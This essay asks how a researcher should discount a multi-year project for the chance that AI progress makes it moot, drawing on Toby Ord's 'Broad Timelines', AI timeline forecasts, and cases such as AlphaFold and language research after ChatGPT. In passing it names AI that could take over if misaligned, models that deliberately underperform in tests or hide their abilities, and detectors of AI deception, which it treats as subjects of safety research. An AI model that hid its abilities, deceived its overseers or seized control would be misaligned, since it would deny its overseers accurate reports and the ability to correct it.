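# Whether a 50% chance of being overtaken by AI progress should change how much a researcher invests in a project

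## The question, and Toby Ord's answer to it

A person who starts a new field, writes a book or builds an institute may wait five or ten years for the work to have any effect, and by then AI may have advanced so far that the work no longer matters. A project becomes moot if AI progress removes some or all of its intended benefit before the project has its effect. That effect can come well after the researcher has stopped working on the project. A finished book, for example, has no effect while it waits to be published.

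Suppose a researcher is considering a five-year project of this kind and thinks there is a 50% chance that AI gets there first. The researcher might easily treat that chance as a certainty and drop the project for something that will pay off by next summer, or decide that forecasts about AI are too shaky to plan around and carry on as if the risk were zero.

Toby Ord argues against both in *Broad Timelines*, an essay dated 19 March 2026. Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative and wrote *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival. He made the case again that summer in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. He argues that researchers should reduce a project's value in proportion to the chance that it arrives too late, then compare the result with the value of whatever else they could be doing. He thinks the slow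 project is still the better choice quite often.

### Expected value and the haircut

The argument rests on expected value, which is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant application with a 1 in 4 chance of bringing in £40,000, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £10,000. This is an average over the possible outcomes, not an amount any applicant would receive, and it is useful for comparing options before anyone knows how they will turn out.

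The value of most research, unlike that of a grant, isn't measured in pounds. Holden Karnofsky, in *Bayesian Mindset*, weighs the practical pros and cons of using probabilities and expected values to make decisions, including ones that don't obviously lend themselves to it. Whether to spend five years on a book is surely one of those, since nobody can say what a book is worth in any unit. But a researcher can often say that one project, if it succeeded, would matter about three times as much as another, and Ord's argument requires only such ratios.

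The haircut is the fraction that a researcher takes off a project's expected value for the chance that it becomes moot. Take a project worth V if it pays off in time and nothing if AI arrives first, and let p be the probability that AI arrives first. Then:

Expected value = (1 − p) × V + p × 0 = (1 − p) × V

In this simple case, the haircut equals p. A 20% chance of being too late reduces the project's expected value by a fifth, and a 50% chance reduces it by half. Expected value falls steadily as p rises and reaches zero only when being too late is certain. If the project would keep some of its value even after AI had overtaken it, the haircut is smaller than p.

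### Transformative AI as the deadline

To estimate p, the researcher has to specify what would overtake the project, and by when. In this field, "timelines" means a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a given milestone. People use similar names, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "human-level AI", for very different milestones, so their dates are hard to compare.

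Ord sets a high bar for transformative AI. He defines it as AI that is at least doubling the pace of science and technology, and that could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims contrary to those of the people it is supposed to serve. He admits the threshold is vague, and compares the situation to hikers climbing towards a cloud, who can't name the step at which they enter it but still do well to rope themselves together beforehand. He sets the bar this high because he sees that point as the deadline for having an impact. Most people working on the risks of AI want their plans to pay off before then, and plans that mature later are likely to suffer serious disruption.

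That deadline may not apply to every researcher. A researcher building a statistical software package could find it superseded years before any AI could seize control of a government. The haircut is calculated the same way, but p has to refer to the event that would spoil the project, so Ord's figure for p does not carry over.

Ord's title refers to the shape of the distribution. Well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will come, and he thinks it unreasonable for any one person to assume that the others have all misread the evidence. Many forecasters are also uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those with short timelines, has a distribution that stretches across more than two decades. So Ord wants people to hold broad timelines instead of short or long ones.

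This matters for the slow project because planning around a single date makes the decision yes-or-no. A researcher who plans around 2031, and whose project would pay off in 2032, concludes that it will be a year late. If they used a distribution of dates instead, they would see a middling chance of being late and a middling chance of being in time, perhaps by decades. The same reasoning is also a case against ignoring the risk. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year but changes nothing because the experts also find it credible that it won't. He doesn't think people can wait for the uncertainty to clear either, because it probably won't until the events are upon them.

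### A book that may come out too late

Ord applies the argument to his own writing. Before he wrote *The Precipice*, he wondered whether to bother, since AGI might be too close, but there turned out to be time. After it came out, he believed for a while that there could not be time for another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect. The author has to plan it, get a contract and write it, the publisher needs time to bring it out, and it takes another year or more for enough people to read it for it to matter. He puts the chance of transformative AI within the next five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value he would have given it without considering AI. That leaves a 1 in 5 chance that he will regret the project ("kicking myself", in his words), but losing a fifth of the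 expected value is not much of a reason to abandon a project that was clearly the best one available.

Whether it is the best one available depends on how much projects differ, and Ord thinks they differ a great deal. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that a slow project with ten times the impact of the quick alternative would still have eight times the impact after the 20% reduction. He gives examples from his own career. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Allan Dafoe first spoke to him of "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord had to ask what the phrase meant. Governments now compete for the people who entered that field early.

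These examples are successes, and someone founding an organisation today can't expect the average result of the organisations people still talk about. The tenfold advantage therefore has to be an expected value that accounts for likely failures. Giving What We Can also took 17 years to reach its present size, while the 20% discount covers only five. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, so on his own view a project that needed 17 years from now would more likely than not come too late. He partly concedes this in the interview, saying that we may not have 17 years, but points out that within about five years of his first thinking of the idea, dozens of people were already working on it and related projects. A tenfold advantage would also outweigh the larger discount needed for 17 years, though an advantage of one and a half times would not.

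Ord guesses that if people found that their best option took five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after they allowed for AI timelines. He supports this guess by remarking that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He also says in the interview that perhaps half of the plans that would pay off in the 2030s should be replaced by something quicker.

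Ord told 80,000 Hours that he was frustrated to hear people say everybody should do only work with demonstrable results within about twelve months. Such a rule would stop someone in another profession from taking a year to retrain for AI policy, even though that may be what they should do. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that he had not heard anyone go quite so far. Ord conceded that the people who say this may only want to nudge a community they think does too much slow work, and that they might be right.

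### When the chance is one half

Ord's own figure is 20%, and a 50% chance of being overtaken is considerably worse. Wiblin introduced the 50% figure in his interview with Ord, recorded on 2 July 2026.

Ord had been describing what he calls anticipated regret. He imagined himself three and a half years into a new book, with the manuscript done and the publisher typesetting it, when transformative AI arrives. He would feel dreadful, and expecting to feel that way affects people's choices. Wiblin then observed that even a 50% discount is not that big compared with the differences that already exist between projects. Ord agreed and said that people need to stop asking whether there is some chance they will "feel like a chump". He added that no textbook on rationality tells anyone to decide that way.

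In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the written summary published on 6 August, 80,000 Hours (2026) says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that an impact 10 or 100 times greater would easily outweigh the loss. The arithmetic is right, since a project with ten times the impact of its rival would still be five times as good after losing half its value, and so would still be the better choice.

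But Ord endorsed the 50% figure in a single word and never worked through a case in which it would change his mind. Suppose the slow project would do 30% more good than a quick one that carries almost no risk of being overtaken. With a 20% discount for that risk, the slow project is still slightly better (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times the value of the quick one), but with a 50% discount it is much worse (0.65 times). The answer at even odds therefore depends much more on the claim that projects differ by large multiples. That may be true for someone choosing between founding a field and writing policy memos, but not for someone choosing between two papers.

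The remark about the chump holds whatever the probability. Whether a decision was good is a separate question from how it turned out. A homeowner whose house never burns down did not waste the insurance premiums, and a researcher whose book is overtaken by AI did not necessarily choose badly, provided the odds and the stakes justified the attempt when she made it. Feeling foolish afterwards reflects the outcome, which she knew from the start might be bad.

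A stronger challenge is that the haircut leaves out differences in how much good the work does. Ord notes in the essay that AI safety and AI governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so an extra person does more good now, and that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. Wiblin read out a comment on the essay from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who agreed with much of it but still thought that most people should focus on short timelines. Greenblatt argued that work aimed at the next few years has more leverage, partly because less will have changed by the time it is needed and partly because an early arrival is more dangerous. He also expects such work to be more useful if AI turns out to be slow than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI turns out to be fast. His timelines are also shorter than Ord's. He puts the chance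 that AI fully automates AI research and development within five years at 50%, which is the even chance in question, though for a different milestone from Ord's.

Ord conceded that he had "maybe focused too much on this haircut possibility" and agreed with most of Greenblatt's points, but denied that they apply to everyone. Someone with a decent chance of rising to a senior government post on AI policy by 2035, for example, should probably keep climbing. This reply seems fair as far as it goes. Greenblatt's reasons add to the case for quicker work, perhaps a lot, and anyone who works on AI risk has to estimate how much. But they don't bring back the rule that a 50% chance of being late settles the matter. They also concern work meant to make AI go well. A linguist compiling a dictionary of a dying language has to apply the haircut if AI would really make the dictionary pointless, but she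 has no special reason to think that her field gains leverage from AI arriving early.

### A five-year project and five short ones

For example, a researcher with five years to allot could spend them on one project. The project is worth 100, in arbitrary units, if AI doesn't overtake it in that time and 0 if AI does. The 100 already allows for the ordinary ways research fails, so AI is the only remaining risk. The chance that AI overtakes the project within the five years is 50%, so its expected value is 50.

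How the risk is spread across the five years also matters. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of being overtaken in a given year, if it has not happened already, is the same every year. A 50% chance of getting through five years then implies a risk of about 12.9% a year, since 0.871⁵ ≈ 0.5. The chance that AI has not yet overtaken the project is 87% after one year, 76% after two, 66% after three, 57% after four and 50% after five. Someone who expects a breakthrough around a particular date would prefer a rate that rises and then falls, but a constant rate is a reasonable starting point for someone with no such date in mind.

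Her alternative is to do five one-year projects in a row. Each is worth 8 if it pays off before AI arrives and nothing otherwise, so together they are worth 40 if AI interrupts none of them. The risk each year is the same as for the long project, but the first short project is exposed to only one year of it. The fifth pays off when the long project would have, so it has a 50% chance of coming too late.

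## What would make the project moot, and how likely that is

The example of the researcher with five years to allot assumed a 50% risk. A real researcher has to estimate the risk herself, and people call a project moot for at least four different reasons. Some of these could arise next year and others might take decades, so a forecast for one may be useless for another.

### Four ways for AI to overtake a project

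Ord means the moment when the window for influence closes. Suppose a policy researcher is designing a way for the United States and China to check each other's compliance with an agreed limit on AI training. Her design is useful only while governments can still adopt such a limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), writes of a "Point of No Return", after which nothing people decide makes any practical difference to the outcome. If her design is ready a month after that point, it is worthless, and a better design later can't make up the loss.

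AI could also become able to do the same work quickly and cheaply. A team might plan to spend three years reading transcripts of AI agents and labelling every instance of deception, so that other people can train a detector on the labels. If a model can do all of that in a week in 2029, people will be able to get the labels then even without the team's work. The team's three years of effort will only have made them available a little earlier.

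Developers could also replace the models the researcher is studying. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. One could spend four years mapping a single model, only for developers to abandon its whole design. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, neither transformers nor the large language models built on them existed, and he expects that another nine years would probably bring changes of similar importance. A map of one model can also go out of date without such a large change, if its developer releases a successor that works differently inside.

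Finally, someone may solve the problem, or it may disappear. A researcher building a monitor to catch models that deliberately underperform in tests could learn that a developer has found a way to train them not to. Or governments might ban the type of system she was trying to make safe. Her project would then lose its purpose, but mostly because she had the outcome she wanted.

Because of these differences, the same forecast about AI in 2029 is a reason to speed up the treaty design and possibly a reason to put off the labelling. If the risk of the treaty designer's window closing is 12.9% a year, as in the earlier example, each year of delay reduces her chance of finishing in time by about an eighth, and she gains nothing by waiting. The labelling would take its team three years by hand. If they expect AI tools to cut that to three months two years from now, they could do something else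 until then and still finish nine months sooner than if they started by hand today.

A project may be exposed to more than one of these events. The treaty design could come too late, or an AI could produce an equally good one in an afternoon. Adding the chances together would overstate the risk, because both might happen. If the researcher puts the chance that the window closes before her payoff date at 20%, and the chance that AI can do the work by then at 40%, the chance of at least one is between 40% and 60%, and would be 52% if the two were independent. The same advances in AI would probably bring about both, so the figure is likely to be nearer 40%.

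Published forecasts mostly concern how capable AI will be, which helps in estimating the risks from the closing window and from cheap AI labour. They rarely cover when developers will drop a particular design or when someone will solve a particular problem. For those events, the researcher has to rely on her own field's record. If the last few models she studied each stayed in use for about 18 months, the current one will almost certainly fall out of use before a four-year study of it ends, whatever anyone believes about transformative AI.

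### From an event to a probability

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast in *Broad Timelines* is a convenient example of the procedure because Ord breaks it down by US presidential term. The forecast is for AI that matches or beats the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current term, which ends in January 2029. He gave 35% to the next term and 13% to the one after, leaving 24% for later dates. The cumulative chance is therefore 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037.

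The researcher starts by specifying the event that would make her project moot, precisely enough that two people could agree on whether it had happened. Mowshowitz lists several events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the development of an AI with certain abilities, its effects on the physical world, and a visible takeover, and these could be years apart. Ord suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that even an extraordinarily intelligent system might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level, because some experience takes calendar time to acquire. If a project would become moot only once AI was doing senior officials' work, its deadline could fall well after the date in a forecast of AI's abilities.

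Next she works out when her results will be used. Say she is developing a test for whether a model is hiding its abilities, and she starts in December 2026. The experiments take two years, peer review and revision take nine months, and companies need another year to adopt the test, so it comes into use in September 2030. On Kokotajlo's distribution, whose median is 2030, her chance of being too late is about 50%. She would put it at only 28% if she counted just the time until the experiments ended.

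She should also expect to be late. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects overran. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and AI forecasters are prone to it too. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter of 2026. The second-quarter update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, came out in mid-August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) attribute the delay to a crunch over other publications and the time they needed to change their model.

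A simple correction is to compare how long her last few projects took with how long she had planned. If they typically took 1.4 times as long, her three and three-quarter years become five and a quarter. She would then expect the test to become useful in early 2032, and her risk on Kokotajlo's distribution would be nearly 60%. On that distribution, the chance of arrival rises by about nine percentage points a year during the next presidential term, but only by about three points a year during the term after that. Slipping from 2030 to 2032 therefore adds much more risk than slipping from 2034 to 2036.

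If the payoff date is uncertain, she can average the risk over the possible dates. Suppose the project has an even chance of paying off in January 2029 or January 2033. Her risk is then half of 28% plus half of 63%, or about 46%.

Ord's warning against planning around a single date applies to medians too. Someone who planned around Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would miss that a project paying off at the end of 2028 has a 28% chance of being too late, and that one paying off at the end of 2036 has a 24% chance of being in time. The 24% comes from the distribution's long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo put 10% on dates more than 25 years away. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that computing power and the number of human researchers grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

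### Two, five and ten years from now

Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years. He also gave a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within the five years his book would need. These figures are enough to roughly estimate the chance of arrival by any date in the next decade.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. On 5 November METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in a report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI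 development by much. It uses the same milestone as Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

Two collective forecasts give later dates. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast answers to defined questions, showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a survey the institute ran in April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and gave 2050 as the median year if that happened. Half of 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

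In the table, an asterisk marks the author's own calculation or interpolation. The interpolations assume the chance rises evenly between the dates a forecaster gave. The last row concerns an "automated coder", a less demanding milestone.

| Forecast | Milestone | Payoff in 2 years (end of 2028) | Payoff in 5 years (end of 2031) | Payoff in 10 years (end of 2036) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Ord, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% | 57%* | 76% |
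| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 9%* | 23%* | 44%* |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | At least 35–65% | Higher | Higher |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Below 50% | Below 50% | Above 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Below 40%* | Below 40%* | Below 40%* |
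| Halstead, in Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder, with no deliberate slowdown | Below 60% | 68%* | Above 80% |

The March forecasts include some probability that the event would happen in months that have since passed without it. Removing that probability would lower Kokotajlo's figures by at most eight percentage points. However, he has since revised his forecasts toward earlier dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that his and Eli Lifland's medians for AI at the level of top experts had moved about a year and a half earlier since the winter.

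For a five-year project, the forecasts with usable figures range from 23% to 57%, and the November forecast is probably higher. Ord remarks that one could do a lot worse than to mix the distributions of experts who disagree. Giving equal weight to his forecast and Kokotajlo's from March puts the five-year risk at 40%, though this is rough because the two milestones differ. A researcher who took the November evidence seriously would estimate a higher risk. So 50% is a reasonable estimate for a five-year project that AI at the level of top experts would make moot. For a two-year project, it is reasonable only if one accepts something like the November forecast.

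According to Mowshowitz, a single report moved Lifland's median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" from around 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress by as much as they now infer. Their extrapolations of the new trend put the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

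There are good reasons not to accept their conclusion outright. Lifland and colleagues hurried the post out and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as small as 1.3 times. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that influential forecasts overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in practice. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he finds that the length of task AI could handle reliably at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts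 implied.

The cautious forecasters have a poor record, however. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This weakens the case for relying on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, although 18 months of faster-than-predicted progress is limited evidence about a date in the 2040s. Mowshowitz thinks the direction of the November revision is right but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A researcher could reasonably do the same and move their own estimate part of the way in that direction.

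She should expect her estimate to change again. Lifland's median for AI at the level of top experts was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by that November, then moved earlier in 2026. A mixture of forecasts changes less than a single forecaster's median. If she adopts one forecaster's latest median, her project will look worthwhile at some times and hopeless at others, even though nothing about the project has changed.

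### Coders and deliberate slowdowns

So far the deadline has mostly been the arrival of AI that rivals experts at nearly everything, but many projects would become moot much sooner. For someone building software for running safety tests, the relevant deadline is the arrival of the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

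In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. On Kokotajlo's figures, a software tool due to become useful in mid-2028 would have had an even chance of arriving too late. The treaty design, due at about the same time, would have faced a risk of less than 28% on the distribution that Ord reported, or less than 10% if its real deadline was transformative AI in Ord's sense. Part of the gap between Kokotajlo's two figures comes from his revision, because the automated-coder median is from the later forecast. But most of the difference between the software and the treaty comes from what would make each one moot. Similarly, the Metaculus forecast in July was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one.

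Even the automated coder milestone is an imperfect guide for someone building software, because it is defined by what a leading AI company has for its own use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's point that these companies keep unreleased models that are more powerful than anything the public can use. A university group's software might therefore stay useful for a while after the milestone. But a small, simple tool could become moot well before it, because an AI doesn't have to replace a company's whole engineering staff to write one program.

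The estimate also depends on whether the forecast allows for a slowdown in AI development. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would happen or how soon it could happen. It then decided to assume in its forecasts that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This is sensible for forecasters, who would otherwise have to predict politics as well as technology, but the researcher needs the chance that AI will actually overtake her project, which depends on both.

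She can put the slowdown back in. Let s be the chance of a substantial deliberate slowdown before her payoff date. Then:

Chance of being overtaken = (1 − s) × (chance without a slowdown) + s × (chance with a slowdown)

Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance that AI overtakes the project if there is no slowdown. The researcher thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%. Her estimate is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. If she used the published 50% instead, she would in effect be assuming that no slowdown could happen. That assumption fits poorly with the post by Lifland and colleagues, who call for an industry-wide pause alongside their forecast. Mowshowitz also says that timelines would lengthen if companies or governments acted together to limit the pace of AI progress.

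Besides politics, forecasters adjust for mistakes in their own models. In August, Brendan Halstead's results from the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of an automated coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his forecast later for similar reasons. He had done the same with an earlier model, and by August he believed that his later date had been closer to the truth. Three months later, both men concluded that progress was faster than the August model had predicted. Models can err in either direction, so allowing for error should mainly widen a distribution rather than push every forecast later.

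### Where a stated 50% comes from

A researcher who says her project has a 50% chance of being overtaken often hasn't done any of this. She may have heard that someone expects AGI in 2030, noticed that her project would pay off around then, and concluded that the chance was 50%. That is right only if 2030 is the forecaster's median, the forecast is for the event that would make her project moot, and any conditions on the forecast hold.

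A forecast's headline year may not be its median. Many people took the title of *AI 2027* (2025) as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The gap between the most likely year and the median can be large when a distribution has a long tail. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reports peaks in 2028, but gives a 27% chance of arrival by then. Someone who mistook the peak for the median would put that chance at 50%, nearly double the forecast's figure.

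Genuine medians often refer to different milestones. Ord mentions the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose median is 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Kokotajlo's 2030 and Ord's 2038 refer to two further milestones. All four dates are likely to come up in a conversation about "when we get AGI", and part of the 15-year spread between them comes from the different milestones rather than from disagreement about AI. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast is for yet another milestone, with an even chance of automated AI research within five years.

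Correcting the mistake can raise or lower the estimate a lot. Suppose two researchers each take from Kokotajlo's median a 50% chance that AI will overtake their work by the end of 2030. The first is designing the treaty checks, which only transformative AI would make moot, so her risk is about 19% on Ord's distribution. The second is writing software that an automated coder could replace. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028, so the second researcher's risk by the end of 2030 is well over 50%.

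## What a project is still worth if AI overtakes it

Some of a researcher's work may still be useful after an automated coder replaces her software. For example, if she spent a year finding out which tests her users needed, an AI writing the replacement could start from her list. The haircut calculated so far leaves out the value of that list, because it is based on the assumption that a project loses all its value once AI overtakes it.

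### Adding residual value to the formula

A project's residual value, s, is what it is still worth if AI overtakes it, as a share of its full value. With V for the full value and p for the chance that AI arrives first, as before:

Expected value = (1 − p) × V + p × s × V

Haircut = p × (1 − s)

When a project has a 50% chance of being overtaken, a residual value of 0.4 reduces the haircut from 50% to 30%, so the five-year project worth 100 has an expected value of 70 instead of 50. Residual value matters less when the risk is small. With the same residual value, the haircut for Ord's book, which has a 20% risk, would fall only from 20% to 12%.

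Residual value should include only what people would lack without the project, so a researcher can easily set s too high. People may go on using a project's dataset for years after AI has overtaken the project, but the project deserves little credit if an AI could have produced the same data in a weekend.

The project's remaining value also depends on how much of the work is done when AI overtakes it. Suppose the work is spread evenly over the five years and the risk of being overtaken is constant at 12.9% a year. If AI does overtake the project, it does so after about 2.2 years on average, with 44% of the work done. So even if every entry in the dataset keeps its full value, the researcher will have fewer than half of the entries on average.

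The value of s can also be below 0 or above 1. Research that sends later researchers in the wrong direction has a negative residual value, so its haircut is larger than p. Research that becomes more useful because of AI has an s above 1, as seems to have happened with the work of solving protein structures by experiment.

### Protein structures after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it helps explain what the protein does. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that working out one structure by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more. Computational biologists instead spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and compared their methods every two years in a competition called CASP.

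Google DeepMind first entered CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, in 2018 and won by an unusually large margin with AlphaFold. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had also entered a method, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that academics who had spent their careers trying to replace experimental structure work now worried that they were obsolete themselves. He still expected predictions to take until the late 2020s to get the fine details right. AlphaFold2 did it in 2020, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that his core field had been "blown to pieces".

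Researchers working on better ways to predict the shape of a single protein lost the most. AlQuraishi's group had spent two years on a type of neural network that works directly on atoms in three dimensions, and DeepMind succeeded first with something similar. He felt he deserved some credit for an earlier idea that AlphaFold2 also used, which was to train a single system all the way from sequence to shape. But a researcher who wanted to publish a more accurate predictor in 2021 had very little left to contribute.

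The experimental structures kept their value. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold2 on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters deposit their results, so decades of laboratory work helped predict the shapes of some 200 million proteins that nobody had determined by experiment. AlQuraishi thought experimenters could carry on as before for several years, but that systems like AlphaFold would start to reduce demand for crystallography, the main experimental method, after three to five years. That hasn't happened so far. Hill and Stein find that the rate of experimental structure determination has hardly changed since researchers gained access to the predictions in July 2021, and that good journals still publish the results.

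One reason is that the predictions are not accurate enough for every purpose. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with experimental data. About 10% of the positions that AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence were wrong by more than two angstroms (two ten-billionths of a metre). Two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals differed by that much only 5% of the time. AlphaFold also left out any other molecules attached to the protein. Errors of this size may not matter for tracing how two proteins are related, but they do matter for fitting a drug into a pocket on a protein's surface.

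Experimenters also found that AlphaFold's predictions made their work easier. They need a rough model of a protein to interpret their measurements, and before AlphaFold they often had none for unfamiliar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) report in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release. Hill and Stein estimate that basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with one.

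The steady output of experiments doesn't prove that a researcher's project would still be valuable after AI overtakes it. Tenured scientists may prefer to go on doing what they trained for, whether or not it is still the best use of their time. The experiments may also become redundant later, as the models improve and researchers come to trust them.

How much of this carries over to AI safety depends on the project. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind was drawn to problems that had a clear objective, a score and plenty of data, and whose main difficulty was machine learning. A competition to build the most accurate detector of deception in AI transcripts would fit that description, and its entrants should expect to be overtaken, as the structure predictors were. A project to work out what "deception" ought to mean for a language model wouldn't fit it. AlQuraishi remarked that DeepMind's way of working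 was good for answering questions, while in most of biology the interesting part was defining them.

The AlphaFold2 case is also too hopeful a comparison, because biologists had years of ordinary life afterward to find new uses for their data and skills. A researcher designing a treaty may not have those years if the window for adopting it closes.

### Language research after ChatGPT

Natural language processing, the study of getting computers to handle human language, is closer to AI safety because its researchers were overtaken by the technology many of them were studying. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers about the experience. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 in 2020 on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years.

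ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Researchers are used to losing a project because someone else publishes first, but Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said ChatGPT did this to whole types of research. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the time, recalled that many students who had started their dissertations had to change direction sharply because the only work left was applying a language model. People also lost interest in some problems that hadn't been completely solved. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who used to work a lot on classifying sentences as positive or negative, says such questions now seem peripheral compared with generating text.

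Some of the large questions remained open, and a few became easier to study. McCoy says that researchers can now empirically test debates in linguistics that were mostly philosophical. Anna Rogers, another interviewee, saw no reason to be upset, because she didn't think the field had solved language at all. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India became more interested in a problem the new models exposed. A system that answers in English and then translates may give a Hindi speaker a maths question about key lime pie, which most people in India have never heard of.

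People's skills kept their value better than their projects did. Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon after ChatGPT came out, her manager told her that the company had dismissed part of the research team and that anyone who stayed would have to build models. She then helped reproduce ChatGPT in open source and used that work to raise money for her own company. Sam Bowman, who used to check results submitted to a language benchmark, now works at Anthropic. Julian Michael, who was a doctoral student when an earlier model made many of his colleagues' projects obsolete, became an AI alignment researcher.

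The original projects account for only part of this. A student who spent four years on a sentiment classifier learned to program, run experiments and write papers, but she would have learned most of that on another project too, so s should include only the difference. Quanta's interviewees have also probably done better than average, because they are people a journalist could find and wanted to quote. Dugan did say that nobody he knew had quit, though some students stopped trying very hard.

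This is probably the best guide of the three cases for a safety researcher who studies current models. Her code and detailed findings could lose most of their value within a year of a new type of model appearing. Her questions might stay useful, and her ability to study the next model would too, unless the work was so narrow that it taught her only about the old one. Julie Kallini, one of the interviewees, started her doctorate in 2023 and drew that lesson at once. She made sure she knew the fundamentals of machine learning and didn't specialise only in what might be passing trends.

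### A benchmark that lasted 14 months

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to measure what AI can do. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has about 50 problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98% on a corrected version of the set. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models from one another.

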